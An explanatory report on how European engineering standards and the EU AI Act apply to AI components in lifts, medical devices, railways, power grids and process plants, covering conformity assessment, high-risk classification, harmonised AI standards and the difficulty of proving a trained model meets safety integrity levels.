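# Sector engineering standards and cross-cutting AI law: who should write the rules for AI in medical devices, railways, process plants and power systems

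## How engineering bodies make safety rules, and what gives the rules force

Failures in medical devices, railways, chemical plants and power grids can kill people. Engineers in these industries have spent decades writing rules for how to design, test and maintain their equipment, and governments have given some of these rules legal force. Firms are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) into this equipment, and the industries' engineering bodies are extending their rules to cover it. Legislators have also passed general AI laws that apply across industries, most notably the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A train or an infusion pump that contains AI may have to satisfy both the engineering rules and the general laws.

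Who should write the rules for such a product depends on who understands its dangers and on what each rule-maker can make a firm do. The power of engineering bodies varies widely, because firms can be fined for breaking some of their rules, while others are only advice.

### What a standard is and who writes it

Most engineering rules are technical standards, documents that set out how to make, test or describe something so that many firms can do it the same way. The EU's law on standardisation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), defines a standard more narrowly, as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application, with which compliance is not compulsory". Nobody has to follow a standard until a contract, a court or a statute requires it.

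Two associations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical equipment), produce most standards for industrial products in Europe. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, so a company takes part by sending an engineer to a committee in its own country rather than by joining CEN. That committee works out the national position, and the national body may nominate the same engineer to the European group that drafts the text. More than 200,000 experts from industry, public administration, universities and civil society take part, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European Standards*.

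Participation in standards committees is uneven. CEN and CENELEC describe European standards as "driven by business", and employers mostly pay for the hours that committee work takes. Small firms can spare few of those hours, and some national committees also charge a fee, according to *How are standards drafted* by Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms in the process. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other small-business groups signed, calls for stronger representation. Consumer, environmental and trade union organisations have no vote, but they can file an opinion during the final vote under the procedure in CEN's *Formal Vote*.

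A European standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national member and sometimes from the European Commission, the EU's executive. If enough members want to take part, a technical committee takes on the work, and all member countries must stop their own projects on the subject. Experts draft until they agree. The draft then goes to public enquiry, when anyone with an interest may comment and the national members vote. Each country's vote is weighted by its population, as itsstandards.eu's *How we work* explains for CEN's committee on transport systems. Unless the enquiry ends in full approval, the committee revises the draft and sends it to a formal vote. Members have four weeks to vote and must justify any vote against. Nobody may change the technical content afterwards. Each member country then adopts the text as a national standard and withdraws any conflicting standards of its own.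 CEN and CENELEC review the standard within five years.

Throughout the process, standards bodies aim for consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". This does not require unanimity, but one large group that keeps objecting can hold up a text, which probably explains some of the vague wording in published standards.

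ISO, the worldwide body, uses much the same process. A proposal needs the support of a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The later draft needs two thirds of the participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. ISO asks the experts in its drafting groups to act independently of their national bodies.

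The European Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that it expects to cut the average to four years, partly through clearer deadlines and "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself as a fallback. Parliament and the member states have yet to examine the proposal. At the present average, a standard begun at the end of 2020 would appear about now, and ChatGPT would have been released two years into its drafting.

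### Why firms pay to read standards and to write them

CEN and CENELEC are non-profit associations, as their *European Standardization* notes, and their national members earn part of their income by selling the standards. Firms buy them because following a standard is usually the cheapest way to show a customer or inspector that a product is sound. Without one, a firm has to invent its own tests and then persuade each customer and inspector that the tests were good enough.

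A firm that helps write a standard commits senior engineers' time for years, but it sees the text early and can influence it. A lock manufacturer whose product survives a million cycles has a strong reason to propose a million-cycle test. The engineers on the committee are often the people who know most about how locks fail, so it is hard to separate their expertise from their employers' self-interest.

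Selling standards became harder to defend on 5 March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, a campaign group. As Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money*, the court held that harmonised standards, which the Commission requests to support EU laws, are part of EU law and that the public should therefore have them free of charge. *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) calls the ruling's reach ambiguous, but argues that it obliges the authorities to publish the texts without being asked and weakens the copyright in them. The October 2026 proposal would write free access into legislation.

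### Hazard, risk and the checks before sale: a lift door

The doors on each landing of a lift illustrate the basic terms of safety engineering. The open shaft behind the door is a hazard, a potential source of harm. A worn lock that lets the door open when no car is there is a fault, and a passenger's fall is the harm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual tool for assessing risk, a grid with three or five levels of severity and the same number of levels of likelihood. Manufacturers use it to determine which risks they must reduce. A fall down a shaft is at the top of the severity scale, so the designer has to reduce its likelihood.

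EU law specifies the required result. *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Lifts Directive, requires an interlock that stops the car from starting unless all landing doors are shut and locked, and stops a landing door from opening while the car is moving outside a set zone. The Directive does not specify how to build or test the interlock. Those details are in 14 harmonised standards, two of which, EN 81-20 and EN 81-50, form the basis for the rest.

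Before anyone can sell the lock, it must go through conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. The maker may do this alone for some products, but the law always requires a notified body for lifts and their listed safety components. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. On the most common route, the lock's maker submits drawings, a risk analysis, test reports and a specimen. The notified body examines and tests the design, then issues a certificate or refuses with reasons. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

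The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026) identifies weak points in the system. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and where the required tests are unclear, they may pick one that offers easier terms or a lower price. On another route, the notified body certifies that an installer is competent to check its own lifts but does not inspect each lift. One member state where that route predominates complained that it leads to too many non-compliant lifts. Still, the Commission judges European lifts to be safe and getting safer, and the people it consulted gave harmonised standards much of the credit. The accident figures come from the manufacturers' association because there are no official statistics.

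Some industries ask for a safety case instead of, or as well as, a certificate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The lift's safety case might start from the claim that nobody can fall into the shaft through a landing door, and support it with narrower claims (the lock holds against a given force, the car cannot start while a lock is open, a broken wire stops the car), each backed by a test or calculation. When a product is certified against a standard, an assessor checks whether it passed the listed tests. With a safety case, the operator or manufacturer has to explain why the tests are the right ones, and a reviewer can challenge any step. This is useful where no agreed list of tests exists yet, though a well-written argument may mislead a poor reviewer.

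### Five degrees of force

The weakest kind of rule is voluntary guidance. The *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American body that chemical companies fund, is a standard work on how to look for hazards in a plant, but no law requires companies to follow it.

A standard gains force when a customer writes it into a contract. Britain's Ministry of Defence does this with its Defence Standard 00-056, on managing the safety of military systems. A supplier under such a contract that does not follow the standard is in breach, whatever the general law requires. Large buyers can impose a standard on a whole supply chain this way.

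Courts give a document a different kind of force when they treat it as evidence of good practice. A judge deciding whether a firm was careless may look to a published standard to see what competent firms do. British law gives some documents more weight than this. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the safety regulator can approve codes of practice, including codes written by others. The regulator's L8 code, on legionella bacteria in water systems, is one example. If prosecutors show that an employer did not follow a relevant part of an approved code, the court treats the breach of legal duty as proved unless the employer shows that it met that duty in some other way.

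The European Commission requests a harmonised standard to support a particular law, CEN or CENELEC writes it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it properly covers the law's requirements. A product that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. EN 81-20 has this status for lifts. The Commission stresses in its guidance on lifts that using such standards remains voluntary and that a manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but in practice following the standard is easier. A lock maker that departs from the standard must describe its own solution and satisfy the notified body that it achieves what the Directive demands, while a competitor that follows the standard only has to show that it did so correctly.

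This arrangement gives committees of engineers considerable public power, and the EU has added controls. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, votes on standards that the Commission has requested are counted twice, first for all members and then for a narrower group, whose result prevails if the two differ. This rule implements a 2022 amendment that reserves such decisions for national standards bodies.

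The strongest rules are those an authority can enforce with fines, such as the power grid reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

### Which body is which

Newcomers easily confuse the organisations behind these texts, partly because several of them publish documents with "standard" or "guideline" in the title.

| Body | What it is | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
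| ISO and IEC | Worldwide standards organisations with national members; IEC covers electrical and electronic technology | Publish voluntary standards, which European and national bodies often adopt |
| CEN and CENELEC | Their European counterparts | Write European standards, including harmonised ones |
| IChemE (Institution of Chemical Engineers) | A professional institution whose members are individual engineers | Publishes guidance, trains engineers and awards professional titles |
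| Center for Chemical Process Safety | Part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), with companies as members | Publishes guidance |
| RSSB (Rail Safety and Standards Board) | A company that the British rail industry owns | Writes rail standards, some of which bind firms through their operating licences |
| ORR (Office of Rail and Road) | The British state's rail regulator | Enforces safety law and can prosecute |
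| FDA (Food and Drug Administration) | A US government agency | Decides whether many medical devices may go on sale |

Only the last two are arms of a state. The others depend on somebody else to make their texts binding.

### Why machine learning fits these rules badly

The lift's interlock can be checked because its specification is short and complete. The car does not start unless every landing door is shut and locked. Conventional software can be far more complicated, but as Pouget and Zuhdi explain, engineers can break it into simple parts, check each against its intended behaviour and then check the combination. In machine learning, a program adjusts millions of numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody designs the behaviour by hand. Suppose a lift maker uses a camera and a trained model to spot a child's hand between closing doors. No engineer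 can write down everything that counts as a hand, in every light and every kind of glove, so the examples have to serve as the specification. The notified body then has no complete specification to check the model against. It can run many tests, but a good score on test images is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a situation unlike any of them.

The other difficulty is that products change after certification. A certificate describes a design as it stood on the day of the examination, and EU product law deals mainly with the moment when a product goes on the market. In its evaluation of the Lifts Directive, the Commission concedes that this no longer guarantees safety afterwards, since many products now need updates throughout their lives. A lift does need a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", such as adding a floor, but the Commission found the term so loose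 that owners and installers can too easily argue that a change falls outside it. That argument would be even easier to make about a retrained model, because an inspector can see a new floor but the retrained model sits in the same box as the old one. It may also pass all the original tests and still respond differently to something they didn't cover, such as a gloved hand.

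## The EU AI Act and the four routes by which it reaches these industries

Under the EU's AI Act, a lift maker that fits its doors with a camera using a trained model has to meet requirements beyond those of the Lifts Directive. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses, requires disclosure for some others (people must know when they are talking to a chatbot) and leaves most AI alone. Among permitted systems, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest requirements.

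An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product route. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Article 6(2) sets out the other route, which covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure. The lift camera takes the product route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a similar example, in which AI that times the doors and detects obstacles may be a safety component even if its maker only wanted an efficient lift, because a malfunction could injure someone.

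Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. One stated reason was that the technical standards that firms needed to comply were late.

### What the maker of a high-risk system has to produce

Most duties fall on the "provider", the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name. When the AI is sold inside a lift under the lift maker's name, the lift maker is the provider.

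Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. For the camera, an engineer would keep a file of dangerous situations (a dark glove, a toddler's fingers at the bottom of the frame, a smeared lens), with an estimate of each risk, the measure taken against it and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The engineer must also consider foreseeable misuse and update the file as reports come in from lifts in service. Lift engineers do most of this already, but they are less used to considering fundamental rights, which here might mean checking whether the camera misses dark skin more often than light skin. The engineer must also set the test metrics and probability thresholds before testing.

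Article 10 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given where and how people will use the system. The engineer would have to record where the images came from, who labelled them, what the team assumed and which gaps it found. Pictures from one bright office lobby would not be representative enough for a hospital lift. This article is the Act's main defence against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, but it depends on somebody anticipating such differences, such as people wearing gloves.

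Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it current. This includes the design choices, the training method, signed and dated test reports and the risk file. A lift maker can put it in the same file as its Lifts Directive paperwork, and the Digital Omnibus gives smaller firms a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. It would be useful for the camera to log each time it reopened the doors, each fault and the model version running at the time, so that an investigator could work out why a door closed on someone.

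Article 13 requires instructions for the people who use the system that state its measured accuracy and the conditions in which it may fail. The lift's owner might learn that detection is poor below a certain light level. Article 14 requires that people can oversee, override and stop the system. This requirement suits a control room or a hospital ward better than a lift, where the doors close in seconds and nobody is watching. But the article allows oversight to vary with the risk and the setting, so a door-open button and a way to switch the lift back to a conventional sensor might be enough.

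Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The engineer would produce error rates for different conditions, evidence that the doors stay safe when the camera fails, and an analysis of attacks such as tampering with the training data. A product that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement.

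Article 17 requires the firm to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data handling, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Firms that already run such a system under a sector law may add the AI elements to it.

A provider that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. But none of the articles gives a number for how often the camera may miss a hand. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards for such details, as the Lifts Directive relies on EN 81-20, but most of the AI Act's standards do not exist yet.

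### Four industries, four routes

The articles apply differently to a heart monitor, a signalling system, a grid control room and a chemical reactor. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from one part of Annex I to the other and left the other entries in this table where they were. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending articles in full.

| Industry | Route into the Act | Do Articles 9 to 15 and 17 apply directly? | Who checks the AI before use |
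|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A (points 11 and 12) | Yes | A notified body, within the device's own assessment |
| Rail | Annex I, Section B (point 17) | No | The bodies that rail law provides for |
| Electricity supply | Annex III, point 2 | Yes, for safety components | The provider itself |
| Process plants: pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres | Annex I, Section A (points 7 and 5) | Yes, where the product needs outside assessment | A notified body |
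| Process plants: machinery | Annex I, Section B (point 21, since July 2026) | No | Whoever the Machinery Regulation provides for |
| Process plants: the site as a whole | None | No | Nobody under the AI Act |

For medical devices, the full set of requirements applies alongside the medical device regulations. The notified body that examines the device also examines the AI, and existing notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A device that its maker may certify without a notified body, as is the case for most devices in the lowest-risk class, does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1), so it is not high-risk. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a Section A law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

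Rail suppliers have far less to do under the Act itself. Only a few provisions apply to Section B products, chiefly the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and a group of articles that amend the sector laws. One of these, Article 106, obliges the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 "into account" when it writes rules on AI safety components under the rail interoperability directive. Until the Commission writes such rules, the maker of an AI signalling component has no duty under Articles 9 to 15. When it does write them, it may adapt those requirements, and it need not consider Article 17 on quality management.

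The Act reaches the electricity sector through the way an operator uses AI. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, along with water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines apply this category only if the operator is a "critical entity", one that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. Operators need not tell suppliers whether they are designated, so a supplier may not learn that its product must meet the high-risk rules until it sees the tender documents. The provider then assesses its own system, without the outside check by a notified body that a lift door gets.

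Process plants are the hardest to place because the Act is built around products, and a refinery is not sold as one. An AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown falls under the pressure equipment law, and one that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown falls under the law on equipment for explosive atmospheres. Both laws are in Section A. AI in a compressor may come under the Machinery Regulation, which moved to Section B after a dispute in 2026. A model that a plant's own engineers build to recommend reactor temperatures may not be part of any listed product. The EU's Seveso III Directive, on major accidents, covers the site, but Annex I does not include that directive. The high-risk requirements would probably not apply to such a model, even though a bad recommendation from it could contribute to an explosion.

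### What counts as a safety component

On every route except the one for stand-alone products, classification depends on the term "safety component". Article 3(14) defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The Digital Omnibus added a test for the first part of this definition, under which a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. EU lawmakers explain in the recitals that the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk.

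Three new paragraphs in Article 6 draw the boundary more closely:

- Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c disregards an outside assessment that a product needs only because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody.

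The second half of the definition stops a provider from escaping the rules by saying its product has no safety function. In the European Commission's example, AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component.

The new paragraphs leave a gap for property, because the definition mentions danger to property but paragraph 1b covers only health and safety. On a literal reading, an optimiser that could wreck an unattended turbine without endangering anyone might stay excluded under paragraph 1a. A court could well read the provisions together and decide otherwise.

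### A borderline case: predicting when a valve will stick

Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast when a part will fail, is a common use of machine learning in all four industries and a good test of the definition. For example, a manufacturer might sell a relief valve, which opens to let gas out before a pressure vessel bursts, with sensors and a model that predicts when the valve will start to stick.

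If the vendor advertises that a model catches faulty valves before they endanger anyone, the model has a safety function. The Commission's draft includes detecting worn parts among its examples of safety functions, where neglecting the maintenance may hurt people. It makes no exception for plants with other safeguards.

Now suppose the brochure promises only fewer site visits. That sounds like service efficiency, which paragraph 1a excludes, so whether the model is high-risk depends on what happens when it is wrong. Under the draft, missed detections and gradual drift are failures, and leaving a product in an unsafe state is endangerment. A missed warning does little harm if the plant still tests every valve on a fixed schedule, but it can leave a stuck valve on a full vessel if the plant has lengthened the intervals between tests because it trusts the model. The model's maker may never see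 the plant's maintenance plan. A maker that wants to stay outside the high-risk category would be wise to write fixed test intervals into the instructions, though that removes much of the reason to buy the model.

The Commission is more lenient about infrastructure. In its draft examples for Annex III, it treats a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as not high-risk, because existing safety systems keep working independently of it. Some of its distinctions are very fine. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown, as McCann FitzGerald confirm in their summary, but not if it detects them so that a human operator can check them. A system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is also not high-risk. The Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect the stability of the grid,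 but considers the link to harm indirect. Engineers who study blackouts might question that reasoning, since large blackouts often develop through chains of indirect effects.

A recital of the original Act makes the infrastructure category narrower still. It describes safety components in this category as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read strictly, this would cover an AI alarm on a grid but not an AI that ran the grid. The Commission seems to apply it less strictly, since it lists AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk.

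All these examples come from a draft the Commission published for consultation in May 2026, before the amended definition became law. In a companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the requirements start

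The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The articles that amend the sector laws, including the one for rail, have applied since 27 July 2026.

Equipment already in use is mostly exempt. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In industries that keep equipment for decades, the exemption can last just as long. A protection system that a private grid company installs in November 2027 could run into the 2050s without ever having to comply with Article 9, provided its design does not change significantly. Many owners will therefore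 need to know whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

### The standards that are supposed to fill in the detail

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked the two bodies for harmonised standards, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the first deadline was April 2025. The committee missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

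A single committee has to write standards for firms with very different habits. *Sectors duel over required details in EU's AI standardization process* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the IT sector and the industries under traditional product safety law were clashing over how detailed the standards should be, and that the argument centred on the cost to smaller firms. A notified body can check a product against a precise test, as it does with a lift lock, but no single accuracy threshold could suit a hospital scanner, a gas detector and software that sorts job applications. A general standard fits all of them but leaves the hard decision to each maker and its assessor. A 2025 presentation to a Council of the EU working party described the committee's secretariat as paying "extraordinarily close attention" to consensus, which suggests that agreement was not coming easily.

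The committee's risk management group planned to draw on existing ISO standards for medical devices, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 3* (2024). The group also planned a catalogue of AI risks, for which it found a privacy engineer's library of threats useful. A catalogue based on that library is likely to cover data misuse better than mechanical faults such as sticking valves.

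In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on a draft ends positively, they publish the standard without a formal vote and defer comments from the enquiry to the next version. This saves months, but they may publish a standard with known technical objections unanswered.

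The first result is EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management systems for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. The existing international standards that firms had hoped to rely on do not match Article 17. Neither ISO 9001, the general quality standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, deals with reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, according to *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body.

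EN 18286 helps an engineer only a little. A lift maker that follows it has a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but still has no cited standard for how well the camera must detect a hand. Railway suppliers gain even less, because Article 17 does not apply to them. The lack of standards also directly affects makers under some other product laws, such as those for toys and radio equipment, which let a maker avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements, and no full set exists.

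The European Parliament's researchers found that the remaining requested standards were still in development in late October 2026. Of these, prEN 18228, on risk management, probably matters most to safety engineers. It went out for enquiry in May, and the public in Germany could comment until 11 November. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If prEN 18228 takes as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt it by early September 2027 for electricity suppliers to have it when their requirements start in December.

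## Functional safety standards and the problem of proving an AI component reliable

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a numerical target. Engineers who design protection systems have worked to numerical targets since the late 1990s, when IEC published IEC 61508, a standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. A shutdown system that closes a pressure vessel's feed valve when the pressure climbs too high provides functional safety, whereas thick steel makes the vessel safer without relying on such a system. Engineers call the task the shutdown system performs a safety function.

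Several industries have derived their own standards from IEC 61508, so a difficulty in applying it to AI tends to arise in several of them at once. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the derived standards for railway software, process plants and machinery controls, and *AI at work* (2021) adds a second machinery standard, EN ISO 13849. Medical device makers mainly use a separate risk management standard, ISO 14971.

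### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 organises safety work as a lifecycle that runs from a plant's first concept to its decommissioning. For a pressure vessel, the team starts by asking what could go wrong and how often. Suppose a blocked outlet would overpressurise the vessel about once in five years, and the owner can tolerate a burst no more than once in 1,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. The team records this limit as a requirement, along with what the system must do, such as close the valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 12 bar. It divides the job between hardware and software, builds and installs the system, tests it against the requirement and maintains it. Anyone who changes the design later must work out which of these steps the change affects and repeat them.

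A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4, of how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 sets the limit per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously. One failure in 200 demands puts the shutdown at SIL 2. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the hourly scale with those for aircraft and cars, and notes that the car industry's requirement for its most critical systems is slightly lower.

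| Level | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare use: chance of failure per demand | Failure-free testing that would show the upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 34 years, or 30 demands |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 340 years, or 300 demands |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,400 years, or 3,000 demands |
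| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 years, or 30,000 demands |

### How long a test would have to run

To calculate the last column of the table, suppose dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt), which for a test of 3/r hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. A system whose true rate was r or worse would therefore run that long without a failure at most 5% of the time, so an engineer who has seen 3/r hours without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r.

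Demonstrating the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, or about 34 years. The SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ takes about 34,000 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r hours, where r is the hourly limit. In practice, the team would fix the fault and need to start a new test because the system had changed. Testing a thousand units at once would shorten the SIL 1 test to under a fortnight, but the SIL 4 test would still take about 34 years.

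The figures per demand look much easier to prove, since a computer can run a trained model on 30,000 test images in minutes. Suppose the lift doors close 20 times an hour and a hand is in the way once in 1,000 closings. Under the SIL 1 limit, the camera may then miss one hand in 2,000. A test on 6,000 hands without a miss would be enough to show this, and a lift maker could collect 6,000 pictures of hands.

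But the calculation assumes that the test hands are a fair sample of the hands that real lifts will meet, and a test on 6,000 bare hands provides no evidence about gloved ones. ISO and IEC accept the same limitation in their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. TR 5469 derives the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the desired confidence, assuming that test data resemble the data in use. It also suggests adding extra examples of rare but severe events. This is sensible, but to estimate the failure rate, the engineer must then reweight the results by how often each event really happens. Probably nobody has counted this for events such as a toddler in mittens reaching into lift doors.

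### Controlled development as a substitute for testing

Hardware often fails at random. A relay welds shut or a capacitor dries out, and manufacturers know from field records roughly how often this happens. A second relay gives good protection because the two seldom fail together. Software doesn't wear out. If a programmer enters the pressure limit in the wrong unit, every copy contains the error and fails when the conditions arise, so a second copy gives no protection. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove. As software took over safety functions, safety engineers shifted their attention from random failures to systematic ones.

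Nobody can test software for 34,000 years, so the standard controls how people develop it. The tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, list methods for avoiding errors and give a recommendation for each method at each SIL. At higher SILs, the developer needs stricter methods and more independent assessors. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes how these methods fit into a management plan that covers the system's whole life. The belief that code developed with the SIL 4 methods fails less than once in 100 million hours rests on experience and professional judgement, because nobody can measure the failure rate directly.

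One row in these tables concerns AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reads it as advice against using AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. *AI at work* reads the row as covering only AI that corrects errors, and finds the standard neutral at SIL 1. This narrower reading is probably right, and it suggests that the drafters were not thinking of trained image recognition, though their reasons apply to it too. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use the method after justifying it to the assessor. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the standards for nuclear and aircraft software do ban AI at their high levels, while the car industry's ISO 26262 does not mention AI and so does not prohibit it.

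### Why the substitute fails for learned behaviour

The coding rules in Part 3 are good at catching mistakes that people make when they turn a specification into code. A trained model has no written specification to start from, so a team can follow every rule and still not know what its model has learned.

TR 5469 describes several consequences. In conventional software, an engineer can trace each hazard to a measure against it and test that measure separately. With the lift camera, the measure against missed gloves might be training on 5,000 more pictures of gloves. Nobody can identify the part of the model that now handles gloves, and the added pictures may have made it worse at detecting small fingers. Tests based on the structure of the code also lose much of their value. Testers of ordinary software look for inputs that exercise every branch, but a typical neural network performs the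 same sequence of multiplications on every image, so a single picture may exercise all the code and reveal almost nothing.

TR 5469 therefore shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. It describes checks on whether every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis has matching data, whether the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, whether there are enough data, and whether the model's answers stay stable when an input changes in ways that should not matter. A lift engineer could already use these checks, but like the AI Act's data requirements, they only help with scenarios that somebody has thought of.

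In machine learning, "validation" is a step during training that helps developers decide when to stop, while safety engineers use the word to mean showing that the finished system meets its safety requirements. If a supplier reports that a model has passed validation, the customer may take this as much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

### TR 5469: how the AI is used and how well anyone understands it

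TR 5469 covers AI that performs a safety function itself, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function. It divides these three uses into six usage levels. The examples below apply these levels to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the feed valve |
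| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make such decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the pressure sensors |
| B1 | A development tool, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions | A model generates the shutdown logic |
| B2 | A development tool, where the resulting function cannot | A model helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A model adjusts the feed rate, and so changes how often the shutdown has to act |
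| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer predicts energy bills |

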